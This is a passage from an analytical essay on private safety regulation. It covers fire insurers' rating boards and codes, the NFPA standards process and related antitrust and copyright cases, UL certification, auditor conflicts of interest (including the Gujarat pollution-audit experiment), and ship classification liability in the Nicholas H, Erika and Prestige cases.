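The historians Sara Wermiel, Mark Tebeau and Scott Knowles are more doubtful. Baranoff credits cooperation on prices with ensuring that insurers could pay claims after the Baltimore and San Francisco fires, but she attributes the end of the great city fires to better construction and firefighting. Insurers contributed to both through their codes and their grading of cities, as did city governments, which passed the building laws and paid for the water mains and fire engines.

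One of Atkinson's stories shows why higher premiums were not enough. He wrote to the mayor of Boston about a building under construction that he thought would burn, spread fire across the street and kill people. The inspector agreed that it was dangerous, but it complied with the law, so nobody could stop it. The building opened and found tenants despite very high insurance rates. Seven years later it burned, crushing the building opposite and killing several people. The owner and tenants had paid extra for the risk, but their premiums did not protect the neighbours.

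The timing also counts against the stronger claims for schedules. Some local boards were using them in the 1880s, yet Baltimore and San Francisco burned two decades later. Schedules may still have helped, since fires might otherwise have been worse or more frequent. To test this, a researcher would need to compare similar cities that adopted schedules, building laws and better water supplies at different times.

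Many policyholders thought the boards existed mainly to keep prices high. Ohio banned price agreements among insurers in 1885, and 19 states had such laws by 1906. Under an Alabama law of 1897, a policyholder whose insurer belonged to a rating association could collect an extra 25% after a fire. Insurers evaded these laws by buying rates from supposedly independent firms. Riegel writes that after a New Jersey court ruled against the New York Fire Insurance Exchange in 1909, the Exchange sold its maps and surveys to an employee, who resigned and set up a bureau to issue "advisory" rates.

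New York's Merritt Committee investigated the fire insurance industry in 1910 and 1911 and found modest profits rather than the profiteering it had expected. It concluded that cooperation among insurers was often in the public interest, provided that the state reviewed their rates. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that federal antitrust law applied to insurance, but within a year Congress gave insurers a partial exemption. Price-fixing raised premiums, but it also paid for shared inspections and for reserves against major fires.

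### How a private code becomes law

The NFPA now revises most of its codes every three to five years, and the National Electrical Code every three. Anyone may propose a change. A technical committee considers the proposals and prepares a draft, which needs two thirds of the committee's votes in a written ballot. The public then comments on the draft, and the committee revises it and votes again. NFPA members can debate some remaining disputes at an annual meeting before a standards council issues the code and hears appeals. No single interest, such as manufacturers or insurers, may hold more than a third of the seats on a committee. This is known as a consensus process, although not everyone has to agree.

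The finished code has no legal force until a government adopts it. A city council can adopt it by naming the code and its edition in an ordinance, usually with some local changes. The code may also refer to dozens of other standards. Philadelphia, for example, adopted the 2018 International Building Code, which requires builders to follow standards for steel and aluminium written by ASTM, another private standards body.

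Legislatures normally adopt a particular edition of a private code. If a law applied whatever edition was newest, a private committee could change the law without a public vote, and courts in many states would treat that as an unlawful transfer of legislative power. But adopting a fixed edition means the law falls behind the current standards. ASTM has updated nine of ten standards at issue in a recent lawsuit, while the versions cited in the 2018 code remain law. Insurers do not face this constraint, and the Insurance Services Office's schedule applies the latest edition of any standard it mentions.

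### When competitors control the committee

The people who know most about a product often work for companies that make it. Their expertise is useful in writing safety codes, but the work also gives them an opportunity to exclude rivals. American courts have dealt with such exclusion mainly through antitrust law, which lets a successful plaintiff collect three times its losses.

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer could not get the American Gas Association's seal of approval for its gas heater. It alleged that the tests were arbitrary, that competitors influenced them and that gas companies refused to supply gas to heaters without the seal. The Supreme Court held that such an arrangement would be illegal and let the case proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. Refusing a seal does limited harm if customers can ignore it, but a gas heater is useless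 if gas companies will not supply it.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned the boiler code and a safety device that shuts off the fuel when a boiler's water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices, but in 1971 a small competitor, Hydrolevel, won an important customer with a version that included a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice-president sat on the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler.

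The two men helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay complied with the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply himself, suggesting that the device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed the reply to customers. At the time, 46 states had adopted the code, so boiler owners had good reason to avoid any product that seemed to violate it. The Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers did with its apparent authority, even though they had not acted for its benefit. The Court reasoned that ASME was best placed to prevent such abuse. Having an insurer on the committee had not protected Hydrolevel, because the insurer's officer helped the dominant manufacturer.

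*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a vote by the NFPA's members. Electrical wires in buildings often run through steel pipe called conduit. Indian Head made plastic conduit and proposed that the National Electrical Code permit it. An expert panel agreed, leaving the final vote to the members at the 1980 annual meeting. Steel producers, including Allied Tube, recruited 230 people to join the NFPA and vote against the proposal. Allied Tube's recruits included the wife of one of its sales directors. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

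The steel companies had followed the NFPA's voting rules. They argued that because governments routinely adopted the code, they were only trying to influence legislation, which antitrust law generally protects. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the NFPA was a private association, unelected and not accountable to the public, whose voters included people with a financial interest in the result. Companies can still present technical arguments about a competitor's product, but they may be liable if they pack the meeting that decides on it.

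Antitrust suits are a slow safeguard. Hydrolevel sued in 1975, four years after the letter, and the Supreme Court ruled seven years after that. A new company can fail while it waits. Large awards can also discourage standards bodies from writing codes. In 2004 Congress limited damages to actual losses for standards bodies that disclose their activities to the government, but not for companies that manipulate the process.

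### Who owns a code that has become law?

Standards bodies fund much of their work by selling copies of their codes, and they claim copyright in the text. But once a government adopts a code, builders can face penalties for breaking rules they may have to pay to read.

Peter Veeck bought a model building code that two small Texas towns had adopted, and posted it online as the towns' law. In *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled for him, holding that a model code enters the public domain when a government enacts it. The court distinguished this case from those in which a law only cites a separately written standard.

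The non-profit Public.Resource.Org tested that question by posting hundreds of cited standards. In 2023, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that non-commercial publication of standards incorporated into law is fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent. The Reporters Committee's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* describes that decision and the next dispute, which involved a commercial publisher.

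UpCodes runs a searchable database of building codes. Anyone with a free account can read the text, and subscribers pay for tools such as bookmarks and annotations. In April 2024 it posted ten ASTM standards cited in the International Building Code. ASTM sued and asked for an immediate order to remove them. The trial court refused, and the Third Circuit upheld that decision on 7 April 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) summarises the court's analysis of the four fair use factors. The purpose favoured UpCodes because it was informing people about the law, and so did the factual nature of the standards. Copying them in full was reasonable because the law incorporated them in full. The effect on ASTM's sales was unclear because the court did not know how much of ASTM's income came from standards that had become law.

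The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications* argues that the court accepted a worthy mission instead of carefully comparing the two uses. This objection has some force, because a builder could read the same text on either site for the same reason. The Third Circuit did not settle the case, deciding only that UpCodes was likely to win. Fair use also depends on the facts of each use, so it gives publishers less certainty than *Veeck*, which placed enacted codes in the public domain for anyone to copy.

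The Pro Codes Act would instead let a standards body keep its copyright after a government adopts a standard, provided that the public can read the text online for free. An earlier version failed to get the two-thirds majority it needed in the House of Representatives in 2024, and supporters reintroduced the bill in 2025. Homeowners could check a rule for free, but the bill might not allow UpCodes to build a searchable database from the text.

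Standards bodies warn that without copyright they could not afford to keep codes up to date. The Third Circuit took that risk seriously, because outdated codes could endanger the public. So far there is little sign of building codes falling out of date. The organisation that lost to Veeck merged into the International Code Council, which still publishes new editions every three years. ASTM may be more vulnerable, since it sells specialised standards to fewer buyers, but its sales figures would be better evidence than either side's predictions.

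## Product testing, certification marks and who pays the certifier

Fire insurers needed common rules for wiring, but they also needed to know whether a particular switch or fuse was safe, so they paid for a shared laboratory. It became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose marks now appear on more than 22 billion products a year, according to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*. UL later came to depend mainly on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tests, instead of money from insurers.

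### From an insurers' laboratory to a listed company

William Henry Merrill, a young engineer trained at MIT, inspected electrical installations at the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago. *Safety Science Expands to Meet Global Threats*, a UL-sponsored article in Scientific American, reports that the fair had few electrical fires, although 17 people died when a badly designed smokestack caught fire.

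Merrill suggested a permanent laboratory to the insurers he met at the fair. The Chicago Underwriters Association and the Western Insurance Union provided the money, according to UL Standards & Engagement, the non-profit that now writes UL's standards. Brady's *129 Years* dates Merrill's first test report to 24 March 1894 and puts the value of his equipment at $350.

Equipment makers joined insurers in funding the early experiments. By 1997 UL, a non-profit, had revenue of $351.5 million, and *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*, a company history, describes it as supported by clients' fees. In 2012 UL moved its testing and certification into a for-profit company, now called UL Solutions, which listed its shares on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. UL already had a conflict of interest before the listing because it depended on clients' fees, but outside shareholders now also benefit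 when those fees grow.

### How a listing works

A listing starts with a written standard. UL 489 is the standard for household circuit breakers, which shut off the current when a circuit carries too much. A breaker must carry its rated current without tripping, and must trip within a set time at 135% and 200% of that current (27 and 40 amps for a 20-amp breaker).

The manufacturer submits samples for testing. If they pass, the laboratory lists the product and lets the manufacturer use the mark. *Hazardous FPE Circuit Breakers and Panels* (Aronstein, 2024) explains that the manufacturer puts the label on each breaker as its own declaration that the breaker meets the standard. The laboratory has seen only samples, so its inspectors later make unannounced visits to the factory to check that production still matches them. If it does not, the laboratory can demand corrections, stop the use of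 the mark or withdraw the listing.

UL Solutions stresses that certification covers a specific version of a product at a particular time and does not mean the product is free of risk. A manufacturer that substitutes a cheaper spring after the test may therefore be selling a product the laboratory has never examined.

Merrill introduced UL's label service in 1906, after a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre. He had apparently noticed how easily companies could sell fire protection products that did not work. By 1923 more than six million fire extinguishers had a UL mark. The mark was useful on extinguishers because a customer cannot test one without emptying it.

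### Why manufacturers wanted the mark

UL's mark was voluntary, but insurers and local code authorities commonly require UL certification, as Designing Buildings' *Underwriters Laboratories UL* notes, and many retailers ask for a safety mark too. Aronstein writes that electrical inspectors once refused to approve installations without UL-labelled equipment, so electricians would not have bought unlabelled breakers. One listing gave the manufacturer access to all these customers.

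The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) at first named only UL and Factory Mutual, the factory insurers' laboratory, in its rules on tested equipment. Since 1988 it has recognised other laboratories that meet its criteria. Manufacturers can now look for a lower price or a faster test, so one slow laboratory can no longer keep a product off the market. They can also look for a more lenient laboratory, although OSHA can withdraw recognition from one that does poor work.

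### When the client pays

A certifier that depends on clients' fees has to weigh the cost of failing a product against the risk of passing a bad one. Suppose a laboratory earns a profit of $2,000 a year from a manufacturer and expects to keep its business for ten years. If the manufacturer will leave after a failed test, failing the product costs the laboratory $20,000. Suppose also that a false pass has a 1% chance of being discovered, in which case the laboratory loses $1 million in damages and lost business. The expected cost of the false pass is $10,000, so the laboratory makes $10,000 more on average by dishonestly passing the product.

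A laboratory with a valuable reputation, or one that faces larger damages in court, would lose more than $1 million if a false pass were discovered. Random re-tests make discovery more likely. If they raise the chance to 5%, a false pass that puts $1 million at risk has an expected cost of $50,000, which is more than the $20,000 the laboratory loses by honestly failing the product. If someone other than the manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, an honest failure no longer costs it that $20,000, though the manufacturer might still offer a bribe.

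Users of a certificate also differ in how much reason they have to check the laboratory's work. A fire insurer loses money when a bad product burns down a building, so it has a reason to check, much as marine insurers have a reason to watch the societies that classify ships. A builder who will soon sell the house may only want a label that satisfies the inspector.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that the conflict of interest affects judgments. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. But nobody had measured how much changing the arrangement would improve the reports, so Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment.

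### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they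 reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges re-tested a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically within a couple of weeks.
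- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-tests. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also re-tested plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. This let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

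| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings reported at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings at 75–100% of the limit in re-tests | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, but re-tests showed that 59% did. Many auditors seem to have invented readings just below the limit, which looked believable and attracted no attention. The new system reduced false passes by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

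Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly on the plants in the new system. The result therefore cannot be due to better auditors joining the scheme.

The researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits and found it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system enlarge the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the most extreme readings are capped.

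The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution. The regulator's penalties explain this fairly well. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits therefore exposed the worst polluters to severe penalties, while plants slightly over the limit risked little more than a letter.

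Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300. These figures depend on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution and leave out some of the cost of reducing it. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers doing the re-tests might begin to collude with the auditors.

### Competition between vehicle inspectors

New York State relies on private garages to test car emissions. Because the state fixes the price of the test, a garage can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. The test fee matters less to the garage than future repairs, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year.

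In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on the adjustments for cars and neighbourhoods. Since about 7% of cars failed, one more competitor led to a pass for at least one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

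The effect of nearby competitors on pass rates is small, and garages with many neighbours might differ in other ways. Leniency is still the likely explanation, because garages that tested only their own organisation's fleet, such as police cars, had no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

The other comparison uses a test rule that was stricter for newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also resets the computer's internal checks, which take some driving to complete. Cars built from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two checks incomplete, while newer cars could have only one incomplete. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars, which were easier to cheat with, and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

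New garages responded more strongly to nearby competitors than established ones did. The same problem could arise when a regulator opens certification to new firms, although product laboratories have larger reputations to protect than garages do and no repair business to win.

### Federal Pacific's circuit breakers

Federal Pacific Electric sold Stab-Lok circuit breakers with the UL mark for years, and millions of American homes still have them. The company's staff ran the listing tests and later checks on company premises while a UL inspector watched. Aronstein, an engineer who has studied the breakers for decades, says Federal Pacific cheated on these tests and UL did none of its own for the listing or follow-up programme. UL said it had not known about the cheating.

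Reliance Electric, a subsidiary of Exxon, bought Federal Pacific in 1979. In 1980 Reliance told the US Consumer Product Safety Commission that many of Federal Pacific's circuit breakers did not fully meet UL's requirements. In a 1982 filing with the financial regulator, Reliance said Federal Pacific had obtained UL's approval through "deceptive and improper practices", according to Legal Reader's *Controversial Circuit Breakers Still in Millions of Homes* (2018). UL temporarily withdrew its listing from almost the entire line.

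The commission confirmed in tests that breakers failed UL's requirements, but closed its investigation without deciding whether they were dangerous. It said that finding out would have cost several million dollars, out of an annual budget of $34 million (CPSC 1983). Reliance maintained that the breakers would trip at most of the dangerous currents unless somebody had abused them, and that the remaining currents were too low to overheat household wiring.

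Later tests make that defence hard to accept. Aronstein reports on 718 two-pole breakers, the kind that supplies large appliances such as clothes dryers. About 40% failed to trip at 135% of their rated current, and 8% jammed or failed to trip even at 200%. Single-pole breakers did better, with failure rates of 13% and 0.3% on the same two measures. The samples were not random, and owners who suspected a problem may have been more likely to send theirs in, but these rates are far above what UL's standard allows.

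Aronstein estimates that the defects cause about 2,800 fires and 13 deaths a year. This estimate is much less certain than the test results because it combines them with national fire statistics instead of counting fires in which someone found a failed breaker. Fire investigators usually look for what started a fire, such as a faulty lamp, and rarely establish whether the breaker should have stopped it.

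Reputation did not protect the public, partly because most breakers never have to trip, so a defective one can seem to work for decades. Home insurers paid for fires, but without evidence about the breakers, they could not easily trace those losses to the brand or to UL's oversight.

Liability did little for owners either. A New Jersey court ruled in 2002 that Federal Pacific had committed consumer fraud. In 2008 a settlement paid $500 to each New Jersey homeowner who qualified as an original owner, according to InspectAPedia's *FPE Federal Pacific Electric class action lawsuit settlement notice*. The company had stopped making breakers more than twenty years before the settlement.

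### PIP's breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that it had not declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the implants in its role as a "notified body", a private organisation that an EU government authorises to assess medical devices. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that PIP gave the certifier's auditors extensive false documents and hid all evidence of the undeclared silicone. TÜV Rheinland suspended PIP's certificates after the fraud came to light in March 2010. French courts later convicted PIP's managers and treated the certifier as one of their victims.

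PIP went bankrupt and could not compensate the women, so they sued TÜV Rheinland. The certifier argued that its job was to check the manufacturing process, not the implants. A French court held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported that hundreds of women would have to repay their damages as a result.

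In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the 2015 decision in October 2018. According to the Jersey Evening Post, it held that a certifier with evidence of a possible problem must take all necessary measures, including surprise visits.

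The dispute was therefore about what TÜV Rheinland should have noticed. In February 2021 the Aix court became the first appeal court to find it liable, in a separate case with more than 13,000 claimants (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the court's main reason was that PIP had bought far too little gel from its only authorised supplier for the number of implants it made. A Paris appeal court also found the certifier negligent in May 2021.

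Neither judgment ended the litigation. In early 2023 the Aix court set compensation for 13 women at an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). That May the Cour de cassation quashed all or part of the 2021 judgments from three appeal courts and sent the case to Lyon. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that the Cour de cassation's rulings of January and June 2024 still allow a certifier to be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have exposed the defect.

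These rulings give a certifier a reason to follow up suspicious figures, which matters most when the manufacturer has no money left. But they came fourteen years after the fraud was exposed, and nobody has shown that they made certifiers more careful. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation also changed the inspection rules, requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples.

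### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The Gujarat experiment provides the strongest evidence, but it tested several changes together. The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that each depends on the others. With higher pay alone, auditors could pocket the extra money. With re-tests alone, plants would still choose their auditors, so auditors would still want a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone would not help if the fee were too low to cover the measurements.

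Some separate evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. When the bonuses began, the pollution auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. This evidence is weaker than the randomised comparison because something else could have changed at the same time.

Rotation and the threat of losing a licence look much less effective by themselves. Gujarat's old system had both, and 29% of readings were still false passes. Reputation was not enough there either, although related work by the same researchers found some sign that more accurate auditors could charge more. In New York, the stricter rule for newer cars seems to have removed the effect of competition without changing who paid the garage. Where a test that is harder to fake exists, it may therefore be a cheaper remedy.

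In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. Boiler insurance is close to an exception, because the inspector works for the company that will pay if the boiler explodes. The insurers who funded Merrill's laboratory had a similar interest in accurate results, but no one has compared the accuracy of UL's tests in those years with that of its tests for paying manufacturers.

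## Ship classification and marine insurance

Marine insurers were sharing the results of ship inspections more than a century before fire insurers backed Merrill's laboratory. In the eighteenth century, shipowners, merchants and underwriters (who took on insurance risks for a premium) met at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London. An underwriter there might insure a ship he had never seen, for an owner who knew far more about its condition.

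In 1760 customers of Lloyd's coffee house formed a society to publish a register of ships. The archive catalogue AIM25 describes the society as controlled mainly by underwriters. The Lloyd's Register Foundation says it employed retired sea captains to inspect ships at 16 British ports. They graded each hull A, E, I, O or U and its equipment good, middling or bad. Numbers later replaced the equipment grades, giving rise to the expression "A1", according to *Classification societies* (2022) by IACS, the association of the leading societies that inspect and classify ships.

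Owners cared about these ratings because a poor one made a ship harder to insure or hire out. In 1797 the society began giving London-built ships a higher rating, which angered many shipowners, and a rival register appeared in 1799 (Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping*). According to the University of Glasgow's *Lloyd's Register of Shipping*, shipowners dominated the society that published the new "Red Book", while underwriters dominated the one that published the older "Green Book". Competition nearly bankrupted both societies. In 1834 a single new society, now known as Lloyd's Register, replaced them and published rules for building and surveying ships. It is separate from Lloyd's of London, the insurance market.

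### Plimsoll and the load line

A sound ship can still sink if it is overloaded. In an 1873 book, Samuel Plimsoll, the member of Parliament for Derby, accused shipowners of sending overloaded and decaying ships to sea because insurance would cover the loss. Each extra ton of cargo earned the owner more money, while underwriters and crew bore much of the added risk.

Marine policies usually stated an agreed value for the ship, so an owner who insured a £5,000 ship for £8,000, for example, would gain £3,000 if it sank. Underwriters had reason to refuse such policies, but each policy was shared among many underwriters, and one with £100 at stake would seldom pay to investigate a loss or contest it in court. Fire insurers had the same problem with large city buildings. Sailors who had signed on could be imprisoned for refusing to sail.

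Plimsoll could not show how often owners over-insured on purpose, and a shipowner sued him for libel. But insurance could leave crews unprotected even without fraud. Underwriters could stay in business however many ships sank, as long as premiums covered the losses, and a hull policy paid nothing for a drowned sailor. A royal commission nevertheless advised against a legal load line in 1874, partly because it feared that one would weaken owners' responsibility for safety. The parliamentary committee on boilers had made the same argument about inspection.

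When the government dropped a shipping bill in July 1875, Plimsoll's furious protest in the House of Commons won wide public support, and Parliament passed a temporary act within weeks. A permanent act in 1876 strengthened officials' powers to detain unsafe ships and required a mark on the hull showing how deeply the owner meant to load the ship. Owners could still choose where to put the mark until 1890, when Parliament required them to follow official rules that drew on tables prepared by Lloyd's Register.

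### What a class certificate involves

A classification society now checks a ship's plans against its own rules before construction. Its surveyors visit the shipyard and the makers of important parts such as engines, and attend the sea trials. If the ship passes, the society issues a certificate and the ship is "in class".

A ship stays in class by passing surveys on a five-year cycle. Surveyors do a general examination every year, a more thorough one about halfway through the cycle, and a "special survey" at the end that can take several weeks. For the special survey, they go inside the structure and have the steel's thickness measured with ultrasound. The requirements become stricter as the ship ages. Surveyors check samples rather than every plate, so they can miss serious corrosion.

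A surveyor who finds a defect can impose a "condition of class", an instruction to make a repair by a set date. If the owner misses the date, the society can suspend the ship's class. Suspension is automatic when a periodic survey is overdue. A ship with an anniversary date of 15 April, for example, must complete its annual survey between 16 January and 15 July. If the suspension lasts six months, the society withdraws the class.

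The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) stresses that a class certificate does not guarantee that a ship is seaworthy. The society that issues the certificate has no control over how the owner runs the ship between surveys, and its rules generally do not cover the number or qualifications of the crew.

### Why owners need class

In a 1995 judgment discussed below, Lord Steyn observed that an unclassed ship and its cargo could not be insured at an affordable price, and that no sensible charterer would hire the ship. Losing class can also put the owner in breach of a ship mortgage.

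The main international safety convention also requires ships to meet the structural rules of a society recognised by the flag state (the state that registers the ship), or equivalent national standards. Many flag states delegate their safety inspections to the societies. IACS members also have a power that British boiler insurers lacked in 1870. When a member suspends a ship's class, it informs the flag state, which generally cancels the ship's construction and equipment certificates too.

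Liability insurers also require shipowners to have their ships classed. Hull insurance covers damage to the ship, but an owner may also have to pay for injuries to sailors, lost cargo, oil spills or wreck removal. From the 1850s, British owners formed mutual insurers, called protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, for liabilities that hull underwriters would not fully cover. The clubs in today's International Group insure about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025).

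A single accident could ruin one club, so the clubs share large claims. Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025), from one of the clubs, sets out the layers:

| Part of a claim | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs, through a pool |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Mainly outside reinsurers |
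| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | A further shared reinsurance policy |

For a $300 million wreck removal, the owner's club would pay $10 million, the pool $90 million and the reinsurance layer $200 million. The clubs' captive insurer bears part of the losses in that layer. Cover for oil pollution is capped lower, at $1 billion.

Each club pays the first $10 million of a claim itself, so it has a reason to turn away badly run ships. The other clubs share the cost of larger claims through the pool, so they have a reason to care whether it does. The reinsurance charge gives an individual owner much less incentive to be careful. It depends on the ship's type and size, and Gard reports that the clubs adjust it to the claims record of the whole category. The owner of a crude oil tanker of 40,000 gross tons pays about $23,000 a year, whether careful or not. Any reward for care therefore has to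 come from the club's own premium and its decision to accept the ship.

### The owner chooses the society

The shipowner hires and pays the classification society, and can switch to another. The underwriters and merchants who read the early registers paid for them. The cost of inspection later shifted to the party being inspected, as it did at UL.

The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) tries to stop shipowners from switching societies to escape repairs. IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2025) lists a common procedure for transferring class, and members must follow shared rules on suspension. But those rules bind only members, and more than 50 organisations worldwide offer some form of classification.

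The case of the bulk carrier *Nicholas H* shows the pressure a surveyor can face. Its hull cracked in February 1986 on a voyage from South America to Italy, and it anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor for the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) recommended permanent repairs, which would have meant unloading the cargo and dry-docking the ship. The owners objected to the expense. On 2 March the surveyor approved the ship to sail with temporary repairs. The welds cracked the next day, and the ship sank on 9 March.

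The cargo was worth more than $6 million, but the law limited the shipowner's liability according to the ship's tonnage, so the cargo owners recovered only about $500,000. They sued NKK for the rest. In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that the surveyor had been careless but ruled four to one that NKK owed the cargo owners no duty of care.

Lord Steyn, for the majority, argued that international rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and that both bought insurance on that basis. If classification societies became liable, they would pass the cost to shipowners, who would lose the benefit of their own liability limits. He also feared that societies would become defensive and refuse to examine the ships that most needed it. NKK was a non-profit body working for safety at sea, and it carried out about 14,500 surveys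 a year, any of which might lead to a claim.

Lord Lloyd, dissenting, thought this was an ordinary case of negligence. The surveyor knew the cargo was aboard and that it would be lost if the ship sank. Lord Lloyd added that nobody had produced evidence on the cost of insuring classification societies, and that competition might prevent the societies from passing that cost on.

The majority's argument is stronger on compensation than on safety. Cargo owners can insure their goods, so most of them will be paid whether or not the classification society is liable. But the ruling left NKK with little to lose in court when a surveyor gave in to a shipowner. It did not give societies complete immunity, and NKK had not asked for that. Lord Steyn suggested that a society might well be liable if its surveyor set fire to the cargo with a cigarette.

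### The *Erika*

The *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker registered in Malta, broke apart off Brittany in December 1999 while carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The oil polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. Court-appointed experts blamed severe corrosion in the ballast tanks, which hold seawater to steady the ship. According to ITIC's *Erika* (2024), they concluded that the *Erika*'s classification society, the Italian firm RINA, should have been able to detect the corrosion during surveys that year.

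Another private check had failed. The oil company Total had chartered the *Erika* after its own inspection process, known as vetting. According to the case summary in the CML CMI Database, proper vetting would have shown that the ship was unfit for Atlantic storms.

In 2008 a Paris court found RINA, Total and the people who ran the ship guilty of causing pollution. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, upheld the convictions in 2012. RINA argued that it did not have to pay damages because an international convention on oil pollution directs most claims to the shipowner. The court agreed that the convention covered RINA, but held that RINA had lost its protection by acting recklessly (IOPC Funds (2013)).

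RINA also claimed Malta's immunity from foreign courts because it had certified the ship on Malta's behalf. A French government account in IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2013) explains that RINA had waived any immunity by taking part in the proceedings. The court did not decide whether RINA would otherwise have been immune.

The classification society RINA paid €35.8 million, about 7% of the estimated €500 million in damage. The payment shows that classification societies can face large bills, but only for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness.

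### The *Prestige*

The tanker *Prestige* suffered a structural failure in November 2002 and sank six days later, about 140 miles off Spain. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) had classed it since its launch in 1976. Spain sued ABS in New York. Spain accepted that classification societies should not be liable to third parties for negligence alone, and tried to prove that ABS had been reckless.

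The record in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012) shows how slowly classification societies tightened their rules. After the *Erika* sank, ABS proposed stricter surveys of old tankers and said in a press release that the changes were needed immediately. Other societies rejected or delayed some of them, and ABS did not adopt any on its own. Acting alone risked losing owners of old tankers to a society with easier surveys, though the court did not give this as the reason.

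A rule requiring two surveyors at special surveys took effect in July 2001, two months after the last special survey of the *Prestige*, which never had more than one surveyor present at a time. In October 2001 an ABS investigation of another damaged tanker recommended annual inspections of tanks used for both cargo and ballast, but ABS had not introduced them by the *Prestige*'s final annual survey in May 2002. According to Spain, the ship's failure involved a tank of this kind, which the surveyor had not inspected. ABS had also announced a review of the records of 900 ships over twenty years old, but never carried it out in any meaningful way.

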